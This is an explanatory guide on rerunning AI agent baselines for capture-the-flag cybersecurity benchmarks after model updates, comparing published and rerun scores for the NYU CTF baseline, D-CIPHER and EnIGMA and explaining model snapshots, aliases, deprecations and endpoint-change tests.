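# Rerunning AI agent baselines on cybersecurity benchmarks after model updates

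## What a baseline rerun measures and what can change between runs

An AI agent for security work is a language model run in a loop: the model issues a command, reads the result and decides on the next step. Researchers test such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of deliberately vulnerable programs and files, and report the share that each agent solves. A paper that introduces a new agent usually compares its score with that of an older agent, the baseline. Rerunning a baseline means running the older agent again, often months or years later, and recording the new score. This score can differ from the published one. The NYU CTF baseline, for example, scored higher on a rerun. The agent's code may be the same in both runs, but the language model it uses is usually a commercial service that the provider updates, replaces and eventually withdraws.

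### How an agent attempts a challenge

The benchmarks in this field mostly consist of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security exercises in which the solver must recover a hidden string called the flag. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) includes "1black0white" among its forensics challenges. It comes from the 2023 qualifying round of CSAW, New York University's annual security competition. The solver receives a text file of seemingly random numbers and a note saying the sender insists it is a QR code. The challenge's title seems to be a hint that 1 stands for a black square and 0 for a white one.

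A language model only takes in and returns text, so the software around it, called the scaffold, has to open the file and do everything else. In the scaffold that Shao and colleagues built, an attempt begins with standing instructions that cast the model as a top CTF player and give the format of the flag. A second message gives the challenge's name, category, point value, description and files. The scaffold sends both messages to the model in the first model call.

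The reply might call a tool named run_command to print the file. The scaffold runs that command in a container (an isolated Linux system) and adds the output to the conversation. On the next call, the model may return a short Python script that writes each number in binary and draws the digits as squares. If the picture is scrambled, the model receives that result and can try another reading of the numbers. Once the picture decodes, the model passes the string to a tool named check_flag, which tests whether the flag is correct. The model can also end the attempt by calling give_up, and the scaffold ends it at a limit on rounds or on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

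Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, write the same loop as three functions. At step t:

rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ)

sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ)

Here m is the agent's memory, r the model's response, a the action in that response, s the state of the container and o the output of the command. In this agent, the memory holds the initial prompt and only the last three responses and outputs. Each action feeds into the next memory, so one different command at step 2 can change all the remaining steps. Two runs of an unchanged agent can therefore diverge early and end with different results.

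### Three benchmarks

NYU CTF Bench, the source of the QR code puzzle, contains 200 CSAW challenges from 2017 to 2023 in six categories: cryptography, forensics, binary exploitation, reverse engineering, web security and miscellaneous. Shao and colleagues gave each model five attempts at every challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt produced the flag.

Cybench contains 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, dating from 2022 to 2024. Zhang and colleagues grade each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. An agent scores 1 or 0 on each task, and a separate mode breaks the tasks into subtasks that allow partial credit.

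The XBOW benchmark, from the security company XBOW, contains 104 web applications covering 26 categories of vulnerability. Each application runs in its own container and holds a flag that only a working exploit reveals, so scoring is again all or nothing. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) uses the benchmark to compare general-purpose coding agents with agents that other researchers designed for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

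### What a baseline is for, and why authors copy it

A solve rate means little on its own. If a new agent solves half of a benchmark, the reader needs a baseline to know whether an existing agent would have solved half of it too.

Researchers often copy the baseline's score from the paper that first reported it. Copying is free, whereas a rerun with five attempts at each of 200 challenges takes 1,000 attempts per model, all with paid model calls, and somebody must first get another group's code and containers working. Some old models are also no longer available. Google, for example, shut down its Gemini 2.0 Flash models on June 1, 2026. Even Dhakal and colleagues, who study fair baselines, did not rerun the two specialised systems in their comparison, so they call those rows descriptive.

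A score copied from another paper reflects the conditions of the original run. Dhakal and colleagues point out that papers on penetration-testing agents vary the model, prompt, tools, budget and set of tasks all at once. Among the systems they discuss, MAPTA ran on GPT-5 and AWE on Claude Sonnet 4, while the developers of Red-MIRROR tested it on a selected 50 of the 104 XBOW challenges. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the difference between two of these scores comes from the design of the agent.

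### Five layers behind a score

A benchmark score depends on the model version, the provider's serving system, the scaffold, the benchmark environment, and the rules on attempts, budget and scoring. In a rerun, some of these stay fixed and others change, sometimes without the researcher's knowledge.

The model version is a particular set of weights, the numbers produced by training that govern how the model responds. A snapshot is a version with a dated or otherwise fixed identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview. Papers do not always identify the snapshot behind each result. Shao and colleagues list three Claude 3 snapshots that their software can call (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), but label their results only "Claude" and "Claude 3". Zhang and colleagues note this omission in a footnote.

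A researcher reaches a model's weights through an endpoint, which is the address and model name a provider uses to serve the model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list parts of the system between the researcher and the weights that a provider may change without changing the public name, including system prompts, misuse classifiers, inference settings, hardware and routing.

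Some variation at this layer occurs even when nothing has been changed. A model normally draws each token at random, with the probability of token i proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where zᵢ is the model's raw score for that token and T is the temperature. Raising T makes the model choose the highest-scoring token less often. The raw scores also vary between identical requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) explains that a provider processes each request in a batch with others, which slightly affects the result, and may send successive requests to different processors.

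The scaffold comprises the prompts, the tools, the memory, any division of the agent into roles, and the stopping rules. Zhang and colleagues compared four scaffolds on the same tasks. Their standard version prompts the model to reflect and plan before each command. Of the other three, one prompts for the command alone, one gives the model a persistent terminal, and one adds web search. A researcher who has the code can restore the scaffold, unless a provider hosts it along with the model. In September 2026, Google replaced its hosted Antigravity agent with a version that edits files by line range instead of rewriting whole files, and scheduled the older version to shut down on October 5.

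The benchmark environment is the set of containers, files and software packages the agent works in. Shao and colleagues found that older CSAW challenges needed specific outdated packages, so they distribute prebuilt container images. Their prompt also lets the model install new software during an attempt, so on a rerun the agent will get whatever the public package repositories offer that day.

The rules on attempts matter because an agent with more attempts has more chances to solve each task. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k attempts, so pass@1 allows one attempt per task. Researchers who have run more than k attempts per task can use an estimator for pass@k. The NYU rule is pass@5, so comparing a new agent's pass@1 with the NYU result would unfairly favor the baseline.

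Budgets also differ. Zhang and colleagues stopped their agent after 15 iterations on a whole task and limited each response to 2,000 tokens. They raised the token limit to 32,768 for OpenAI's o1-preview because it often returned nothing under the lower one. Dhakal and colleagues capped spending per challenge at $0.75 for GPT-5 and $5.00 for the later GPT-5.5.

The test for success also varies. In Cybench, an attempt succeeds if the flag appears in a command's output, while Shao and colleagues count a failure to use check_flag correctly as a failed attempt. An agent that printed the flag but didn't submit it would therefore pass in Cybench and fail under Shao and colleagues' rule.

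The layers also interact. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-5.2 began to run about 40% faster in February 2026 with unchanged weights. An agent with a time limit could then take more steps before time ran out, and might score higher with the same model and scaffold.

### Four meanings of "the model was updated"

When a rerun gives a different score, researchers often explain it by saying that the model was updated. This can mean any of four events, and what a researcher can conclude from the rerun depends on which one happened.

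The hardest change to notice is a silent one, in which an endpoint starts to return something different under the same snapshot name without any announcement from the provider. Chauvin and colleagues give some ordinary motives, such as adopting faster inference software, responding to new jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training), or switching to a compressed copy of the model that costs less to run. Providers' guarantees do not rule this out. Anthropic's guide to Claude model names, *Model IDs and versioning*, promises fixed weights for each model ID, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally alters behaviour slightly.

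Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether OpenAI model names refer to stable endpoints. They collected 69,600 observations of a configuration code that OpenAI attaches to its responses, across six model names and two months, and found no endpoint stable enough to serve as a fixed reference, even among dated snapshots. A new code shows that some part of the configuration changed, but not whether the answers did. If a baseline's score changes under the same snapshot name, the researcher can conclude that the endpoint or chance produced a different result, but can't conclude from the score alone that the weights changed.

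Providers sometimes announce changes to a model whose name stays the same. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encode images, kept both names, and advised customers to rerun evaluations that involve image inputs. Researchers can learn from such a notice when the models changed and which tasks may be affected.

An alias is a model name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot, so the same code can call a different snapshot in a later run. On January 13, 2026, for example, OpenAI pointed gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model, at a December 2025 snapshot and left the October one available under its dated name. Anthropic offered the alias claude-3-7-sonnet-latest for convenience during development and recommended the dated name for anything that had to behave consistently.

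This is the best case for a rerun, because the researcher can run the old agent on both snapshots in the same week. With enough attempts to average out chance, and with everything else equal, any difference in results comes from the snapshots as the provider serves them. The method fails if the original paper gives only the alias and no access date. OpenAI updated the model behind its chat-latest alias in August, October and November 2026, so the alias alone doesn't identify which snapshot the paper used.

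You can't reliably tell from a model name's form whether it is an alias. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI's reference page for GPT-6 Astra lists the undated gpt-6-astra as the model's only snapshot.

A provider can also release a new snapshot under the same product name while the older identifier still points to the older snapshot. For example, gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-0125-preview are both "GPT-4", and the NYU scaffold supports both. Requests still reach the snapshot they specify, but when two papers report "GPT-4", a reader may assume they used the same model. A rerun on the newer snapshot measures how the old scaffold performs with that version, and this is the figure to use if the new agent ran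 on it too. The rerun does not correct the published score, which still applies to the older snapshot. A single release can combine this case with a moved alias. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant under its existing name, and chat-latest pointed to the new version the same day.

A successor model is a different model with its own name, such as GPT-5.2, which followed GPT-5. Running an old scaffold on a successor creates a new system, so the result cannot confirm or refute the published score. It does show how well the old scaffold performs with the newer model. A new agent that uses the same successor should beat the old scaffold's new score before anyone credits the agent's design.

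The old scaffold may not work the same way with the new model, either. GPT-5's default reasoning setting was medium and GPT-5.1's was none, so a researcher who changed only the model name would also have turned off reasoning. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and it allows tool calls only through OpenAI's Responses interface. A scaffold that calls tools through the older Chat Completions interface needs rewriting before it can run.

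Providers sometimes route requests for an old model name to a newer model. In its guide to model names, Google says that stable models "usually" do not change and gives gemini-3.5-flash as the example. On October 8, 2026, Google deprecated that model and began routing requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash. A researcher who reran a Gemini 3.5 Flash baseline the following week without changing any settings would have measured the old scaffold running on gemini-3.6-flash.

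## Deciding whether to rerun: the NYU CTF baseline

The NYU CTF baseline is the agent that Shao and colleagues built in 2024 to try out their benchmark. Newer models came out within a year, so anyone comparing a new agent with the baseline had to decide whether to rerun it or use the published scores. The developers of D-CIPHER, a new agent, reran it in 2025. With a newer model, the baseline solved 26 of the 200 challenges, up from a best of 10 in 2024. D-CIPHER's lead over the rerun baseline was less than half its lead over the published score.

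### The published scores

Shao and colleagues ran their agent with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Mixtral and LLaMA. Besides the limit of five attempts per challenge, each model had 48 hours in total, in imitation of a real competition. The paper gives the share solved in each category but no overall figure, so a reader who wants a total has to convert the percentages back into challenges. GPT-4 solved 6.67% of the 15 forensics challenges, for example, which is one challenge, and 9.80% of the 51 in reverse engineering, which is five. In the order cryptography, forensics, binary exploitation, reverse engineering, web and miscellaneous, the sums are:

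GPT-4: 0 + 1 + 3 + 5 + 1 + 0 = 10 of 200 (5.0%)

Claude 3: 3 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 8 of 200 (4.0%)

GPT-3.5 also solved 8, while Mixtral and LLaMA solved none. Each challenge is worth half a point, so only two challenges separate GPT-4 from the much older GPT-3.5. About 7% of GPT-4's failures came from being unable to connect to the challenge, so a rerun with more reliable connections might score higher even with the same model.

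### The 2025 rerun

The NYU baseline uses one agent, while D-CIPHER divides the work among several. An Auto-prompter explores the challenge and writes the opening prompt. A Planner then breaks the problem into tasks and hands each to an Executor, which starts with a fresh conversation and returns a summary. On the QR code puzzle described earlier, the Planner first had Executors examine the file of numbers, then read their summary and delegated the conversion and the search for the flag.

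D-CIPHER's developers reran the NYU baseline with three models "to measure the impact of recent updates to the LLM models". The baseline solved 13.0% of the benchmark with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.0% with either GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives both sets of results as the number of challenges solved.

| Category (challenges) | GPT-4, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, rerun | GPT-4o, rerun | Claude 3, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rerun |
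|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography (52) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Forensics (15) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Binary exploitation (39) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reverse engineering (51) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Web (19) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Miscellaneous (24) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total (200) | 10 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 26 |

(D-CIPHER's developers list 53 cryptography and 38 binary exploitation challenges, but their percentages only work out with the 2024 counts of 52 and 39.)

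The old agent solved 18 more challenges with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with Claude 3. It improved in every category, and half of the gain was in reverse engineering. GPT-4 Turbo solved only two more challenges than GPT-4. It solved five more in cryptography and miscellaneous combined, but one fewer in each of forensics, binary exploitation and web. The number of challenges whose outcome changed may be larger than these figures show, since a model can lose one challenge and gain another in the same category.

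The rerun may not have kept the five-attempt rule. The D-CIPHER paper describes each run of its agent as an attempt at one challenge and gives no number of repeats for either D-CIPHER or the baseline. The rule matters a great deal for challenges that a model solves only some of the time. Shao and colleagues examined transcripts from the web challenge "smug-dino", in which GPT-4 found the flag in 47% of its conversations. If attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.53⁵, or about 96%.

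This was evidently the only web challenge that GPT-4 solved in 2024. In the rerun, neither GPT-4 Turbo nor GPT-4o solved any web challenge. That would be unsurprising with one attempt but rather surprising with five. A model that was worse at this challenge, or a fault in the challenge's server, could also explain it. If the rerun did allow only one attempt, the old agent's real gain since 2024 is larger than the difference in scores, because four more attempts could only have added successes.

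The test for success may have changed too. The 2024 test required the model to submit the flag. D-CIPHER's developers counted a challenge as solved if the flag appeared anywhere in the conversation, even if no agent submitted it. They do not say which test they applied to the baseline.

None of this is evidence of a silent change, because the "recent updates" were new models and snapshots that the researchers selected by name. The rerun used claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 and gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, none of which the 2024 software supported. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are successor models. GPT-4 Turbo is the closest to a repeat of the original, but its snapshot is later than the two GPT-4 previews available to Shao and colleagues. To look for a silent change, the researchers would have had to call one of the old snapshots again, under the old rules, and compare the results.

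### How the rerun changed D-CIPHER's lead

D-CIPHER solved 19.0% of the benchmark with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its lead depends on which baseline score one subtracts:

Against GPT-4 in 2024: 19.0 − 5.0 = 14.0 points

Against the rerun with Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 19.0 − 13.0 = 6.0 points

The old single agent gained 8 of the 14 points without D-CIPHER's division of labor, which a reader with only the copied score might have credited for all 14. Most of the 8 points presumably come from the better model, although a change in the number of attempts or in connection reliability could have contributed. D-CIPHER's design might explain the remaining 6 points, or 12 challenges.

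With other models there is less to explain. D-CIPHER's lead over the rerun baseline is 4.5 points with GPT-4o and half a point with GPT-4 Turbo. Half a point is one challenge. The developers conclude that the higher performance comes from the multi-agent architecture as well as from newer models, and their rerun supports this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but barely for GPT-4 Turbo. They also overstate the result slightly when they write that D-CIPHER beats the baseline in every category with both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. With Claude, the two agents tie in forensics and web. (Whether a difference such as 19% against 13% is larger than chance would produce is a question for a later section.)

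The rerun also helps show which part of D-CIPHER improves the score. When the developers removed the Planner and ran a single Executor with the generated prompt, the score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 14.0%. This reduced system is 1 point better than the old agent's rerun score, but it would have seemed 9 points better if compared with the 2024 score. The 1-point difference suggests that the Planner accounts for most of D-CIPHER's 6-point lead over the rerun and the generated prompt for little of it.

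The generated prompt may have done some harm on this benchmark. D-CIPHER's headline score of 22.0% comes from a version without the Auto-prompter, which beats the rerun baseline by 9 points. I would be wary of using that margin, because it compares the best of several D-CIPHER configurations tried on these 200 challenges with the only baseline configuration reported.

Even the 6-point figure is a fair comparison only if the two agents had similar budgets. D-CIPHER could spend $3 per challenge, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it reached that cap on 105 of the 200 challenges. The developers give neither a cap nor an average cost for the baseline. If the baseline had less to spend, part of D-CIPHER's lead comes from its larger budget, and if the baseline had more, the lead is understated.

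### EnIGMA's copied scores

The D-CIPHER comparison includes a third agent, EnIGMA, a single-agent system from 2024 with interactive tools such as a debugger. D-CIPHER's developers copied EnIGMA's overall scores from its paper and worked out the category results from its published transcripts instead of rerunning it. The table shows the share of challenges solved on three benchmarks. The last has 50 cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges from the training platform HackTheBox.

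| Model | Agent | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | HackTheBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | NYU baseline (rerun) | 13.0% | 15.0% | 38.0% |
| | EnIGMA (copied) | 13.5% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| | D-CIPHER | 19.0% | 22.5% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | NYU baseline (rerun) | 6.0% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| | EnIGMA (copied) | 9.5% | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| | D-CIPHER | 10.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | NYU baseline (rerun) | 6.0% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
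| | EnIGMA (copied) | 7.0% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| | D-CIPHER | 6.5% | not reported | not reported |

EnIGMA with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13.5% of NYU CTF Bench, one challenge more than the rerun baseline. Compared with the 2024 GPT-4 score, its lead would have been 8.5 points. On HackTheBox, the old baseline did better than EnIGMA, solving 38% to its 26%.

This result does not show that EnIGMA's tools made it worse. EnIGMA's paper first appeared in September 2024, and the rerun of the old agent used a Claude snapshot from October 22 of that year. The two rows labeled "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" may therefore come from different snapshots, with the old agent using the newer one. And with GPT-4 Turbo, EnIGMA is well ahead on HackTheBox.

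EnIGMA's copied OpenAI scores on HackTheBox seem to leave out a challenge that the scores beside them include. The percentages, 16.3% and 18.4%, match 8 and 9 successes out of 49, but no whole number of successes out of 50 gives either one. The effect is tiny here, but a missing challenge is easy to overlook when copying a percentage from one paper into another.

If the snapshots differed, D-CIPHER's 5.5-point lead over EnIGMA has the same weakness as its 14-point lead over the 2024 baseline, though probably to a lesser degree. The rerun baseline gives the cleaner comparison, even though it is weak and old.

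### A later rerun with the opposite order

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran both EnIGMA and D-CIPHER themselves. They mainly studied live competitions, whose challenges are too new to have leaked into training data, but they also tested the two agents on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. They allowed three attempts per challenge and about $3 per attempt.

EnIGMA solved more challenges than D-CIPHER with all three models: 35 to 26 with GPT-4.1, 31 to 23 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 22 to 19 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. D-CIPHER's developers had reported that D-CIPHER did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and that EnIGMA led by half a point with GPT-4 Turbo.

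Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only model used in both comparisons, and most of the reversal with that model comes from D-CIPHER's lower score. EnIGMA's score fell from 13.5% to 12.2%, while D-CIPHER's fell from 19.0% to 10.6%, even though Lee and colleagues gave it three attempts. D-CIPHER's largest drop was in reverse engineering, where it solved 15 of 51 challenges in its developers' test and 6 of 47 in Lee and colleagues' test.

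The conditions of the two tests differed in several ways that could have produced this:

- **Challenges.** Lee and colleagues found problems with 26 challenges, rebuilt those they could and excluded others. Missing challenges alone are unlikely to explain the result, given that the reverse-engineering set shrank by only four.
- **Interface.** The original D-CIPHER puts the challenge description in the prompt and the files in the container. Lee and colleagues modified both agents to work through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. In one run they describe, D-CIPHER had to query the server for the challenge and download the file before it could start. Such steps use up budget, and an agent that passes information between a Planner and Executors might handle them less well.
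- **Scoring.** Lee and colleagues required an agent to submit the correct flag. D-CIPHER's developers had also accepted a flag that an Executor found but never passed to the Planner.
- **Models.** GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came out after both agents, so neither team could have tuned its original prompts for them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Lee and colleagues give no snapshot.
- **Stalled runs.** About 39% of D-CIPHER's failed attempts ended because something in the execution environment hung, such as a script that never finished or a text editor waiting for input. For EnIGMA the figure was 21%. EnIGMA more often ran out of money.

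It is hard to interpret the stalled runs, which are the most obvious explanation. They should count against D-CIPHER if it tends to start programs that never return, but they reflect a fault in the test if the new interface or container setup caused the hangs. The published totals don't distinguish between these causes or show how many of the stalled runs would otherwise have succeeded.

The live competitions provide a partial check. EnIGMA led there as well with GPT-4.1 (9.7% to 5.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.8% to 5.7%), and the agents tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Live challenges needed no rebuilding, so the rebuilt challenges probably don't fully explain EnIGMA's lead. But the live runs used the same modified interfaces, so they can't rule out the interfaces as a cause. Lee and colleagues also report success rates without confidence intervals, so the gaps could be due to chance, especially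 the three-challenge gap with Claude.

The obvious next step, running the unmodified D-CIPHER on the same 180 challenges with the October 2024 Claude snapshot, no longer seems possible. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of a follow-up test in the same paper because it had been deprecated. This is a reason to rerun a baseline early, while the provider still serves the model behind the published score.

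### Copying or rerunning

The model calls for a rerun are not very expensive, although cost is the usual argument for copying a published baseline. Counting failures, D-CIPHER spent an average of $2.06 per challenge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and EnIGMA spent $2.62. One pass over 200 challenges therefore costs about $410 with D-CIPHER or $520 with EnIGMA. Lee and colleagues' design, with three attempts at each of 180 challenges, costs at most about $1,620 for each pairing of agent and model. The labor of getting the old agent to work may well cost more than this.

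A better argument for copying a published score is that it keeps the benefit of tuning by the original team, which knew its agent and wanted it to do well. D-CIPHER's developers chose its features and prompts on a separate set of 55 challenges. Small settings may have mattered, too. When the developers lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.95 with GPT-4o, D-CIPHER's score fell from 10.5% to 9.0%, which would have put it behind EnIGMA's 9.5%. Some of that drop could be chance, but it is as large as many of the leads that papers report.

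A copied score can also come with details of the runs behind it. For 15 submissions to the leaderboard of Shao and colleagues' benchmark, the results for each challenge and the agents' transcripts are public. A researcher can use these to see which challenges an agent solved, compare two agents only on the challenges both attempted, and apply the same test for success to both.

A copied score doesn't show how the baseline performs with a newer model, and for the NYU baseline the model mattered more than anything else. The old agent went from 5.0% to 13.0% in the 2025 rerun, and reached 35.4% in a 2026 rerun with the open model Kimi-K2.5 and four attempts. A new agent that scored 30% with that model would look much better than the 2024 baseline but would be worse than the rerun one.

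Rerunning a baseline introduces its own bias, because the people doing it usually have a competing agent to promote. They have little reason to spend a week improving a rival's prompts, which were written for an older model that behaves differently. Familiarity with the code helps only partly. Nine of D-CIPHER's twelve authors had also worked on the 2024 benchmark, so they were well placed to run the baseline correctly, but they describe no attempt to retune it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

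Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) made several such choices in the Kimi-K2.5 rerun for *CyberEvolver*, which tests an agent that rewrites its own scaffold after each failure. They ran the rival multi-agent systems with the default settings from those systems' papers, limited single agents to 30 steps, and gave all of these rivals four attempts per challenge, while their own agent had up to 16. They defend the difference by showing that their agent's starting version, with no rewriting, gained only 1.4 points between 4 and 16 attempts. This is a reasonable argument, but they did not measure whether the rivals level off similarly.

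The same experiment does lend some support to D-CIPHER, which beat the NYU baseline by 3.1 to 8.4 points with all four models that Fan and colleagues tried. But the budgets were unequal here too. D-CIPHER's default settings allow its Planner 30 rounds and each Executor another 100, while the baseline had to stop after 30 steps.

Both shortcuts therefore tend to make a new agent look better than it is. An old copied score comes from a baseline with a worse model, and a careless rerun uses a baseline that nobody tuned. Averaging the two scores would not remove this bias. It is safer to require the new agent to beat the higher score, provided that score did not benefit from more attempts or a looser test for success. For the NYU baseline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the higher score is the rerun's 13.0%. For D-CIPHER with the same model, it is the developers' own 19.0%, and a researcher who got 10.6%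 from a rerun should look for a fault in the setup before claiming to have beaten D-CIPHER.

As a working rule, researchers should rerun the baseline whenever their claim is about the agent's design and their agent uses a different model or snapshot from the published run. Copying the published score is enough if the snapshot, challenges, attempts, budget and scoring all match. It is usually also enough if the new agent has a newer model and still fails to beat the published score, since a rerun would probably only raise the baseline score. If the old agent no longer works or nobody can get it to run with the new model, researchers can still report the copied score as a historical figure, but they should not attribute the difference between the two scores to the design.

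## Identifying the model version and testing whether an endpoint has changed

Before interpreting a rerun, a researcher has to know which model produced the published score and which produced the new one. Usually the only evidence of which model produced the published score is what the original authors recorded. The researcher can also test whether the current endpoint still behaves as it did before, but most of these tests need a sample saved at the time.

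### What to record

Anyone repeating a run needs the exact model string, the provider, the dates of the runs, the reasoning setting and the sampling settings, such as temperature. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports most of these details, giving the string and provider for each of nine models and a temperature of 1.0.

Five of the nine strings contain a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The two Gemini strings, gemini-1.5-flash and gemini-1.5-flash-8b, do not, and the list gives no access dates, so a reader can't tell which version of Gemini 1.5 Flash produced the result. This matters little here because D-CIPHER solved only 2.5% of NYU CTF Bench with that model. If the Claude 3.5 Sonnet string had also lacked a date, the paper's main result would have been much harder to check.

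The provider matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them. Udeshi and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B through the host Together AI, under the name meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct-Turbo. Together AI added "Turbo" to Meta's name for the model, so the string refers to Together AI's version.

D-CIPHER's models had no reasoning setting, but many current models do. OpenAI's default reasoning setting changed between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so "default settings" is not an adequate description of a run.

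Providers can also remove sampling settings. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic removed temperature and the related settings top_p and top_k from the API version dated October 21, 2026, so requests to that version that include any of them return an error. Earlier versions still accept these settings, but reject non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models. A researcher who wants to rerun an old agent at its original temperature therefore also needs to know the API version, and may find that no current Claude model allows that temperature.

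If the string is an alias, the record should include the snapshot it pointed to. Anthropic's *Mendapatkan Model* (the Indonesian edition of a page in its API reference) describes a request for looking this up. The lookup has to happen on the day of the run. Anthropic's *Models overview* used to say that aliases moved to a new snapshot "typically within a week" of its release, so the run date and release date may not be enough to work out which snapshot was used.

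### What the providers promise

Of the three large providers, Anthropic makes the firmest promise. It promises not to change a model ID's weights or configuration for as long as the ID exists. If a model's behavior shifts anyway, the company suggests that the most likely cause is an update to the serving infrastructure.

Google says only that its stable models "usually" don't change. OpenAI offers dated snapshots, and Chauvin and colleagues observe that providers who do this signal to users that the endpoint will serve a consistent model. But OpenAI says the snapshot behind its chat-latest alias "will be regularly updated."

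The providers also differ in how they retire models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and requests to a retired model fail with an error. Google's rerouting of gemini-3.5-flash requests was easier to overlook than an error because old scripts kept running. Google publishes shutdown dates, and AI Tools History Archive's *AI API deprecations and model retirements* lists them with other providers' dates.

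OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialized variants and possibly as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. Both GPT-4 snapshots that the 2024 NYU software supported were previews. Even a generally available model can get less than six months' notice. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on January 14, 2027.

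These dates set deadlines for anyone who wants to repeat the runs described so far:

| Model | Where it appears | Last day or shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 | 2025 rerun of the NYU baseline; D-CIPHER | Retired October 28, 2025 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | GPT-5, the model behind MAPTA's XBOW score | December 11, 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 2025 rerun of the NYU baseline; D-CIPHER | January 14, 2027 |
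| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | GPT-4.1, in Lee and colleagues' test of EnIGMA and D-CIPHER | January 14, 2027 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed available for about a year after the date in its name. A researcher can check OpenAI's shutdown dates automatically, because the company's list of models has an optional field for them.

### When the original model is gone

A snapshot that Anthropic has retired may still be available for a while on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Claude service, which set their own retirement dates. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, though few academic groups are likely to want this for a single baseline. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its old models and hopes to make the models publicly available again "at some point." It acknowledges that, in the meantime, researchers lose access to them for comparative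 studies.

If none of these options works, nobody can repeat the published run. Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers can keep using the files they have downloaded. They also help locate the cause of a changed score. For example, a group might run an old agent on both a commercial model and a local copy of an open model, then repeat both runs a year later. If both scores fall by more than chance would explain, the cause is probably in the benchmark or the scaffold, because the local weights have not changed. If only the commercial model's score falls, a change in the endpoint is more likely, although a broken container might have the same effect if it affects only challenges that the open model could never solve.

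Open-weight models lose most of this advantage when another company hosts them. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared several hosts of the same open-weight model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, in November 2025. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, was stable throughout, but nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint found a change. The hosts' answers also differed enough that the researchers could identify which company was serving the model.

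Running the weights locally also has limitations. When Leshin and colleagues kept a model the same and replaced only the software that ran it, their monitor detected the switch. A local reference therefore needs a record of the inference software, numerical precision and hardware, as well as the weights. The largest open models also require a server with several expensive processors, which is why many researchers use a host.

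### Log-probability tracking

A researcher who suspects a silent change could rerun the whole benchmark, but this is expensive and the result is noisy. Chauvin and colleagues designed a much cheaper test that uses log probabilities, which some providers return on request. Whenever a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A token's log probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, so a log probability of −0.50 means a probability of about 61%.

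The researcher sends the single letter "x" as a prompt and asks for one token of output. The provider returns that token and the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidate tokens. These log probabilities vary slightly even when the endpoint hasn't changed, so the researcher sends the request N times to collect a first sample, then another N times at a later date to collect a second. If a candidate token is missing from a response, the researcher assigns it the lowest log probability in that response.

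The next step is to average each token's log probability within each sample. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between these averages:

S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here n is the number of different tokens seen in the two samples, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second samples.

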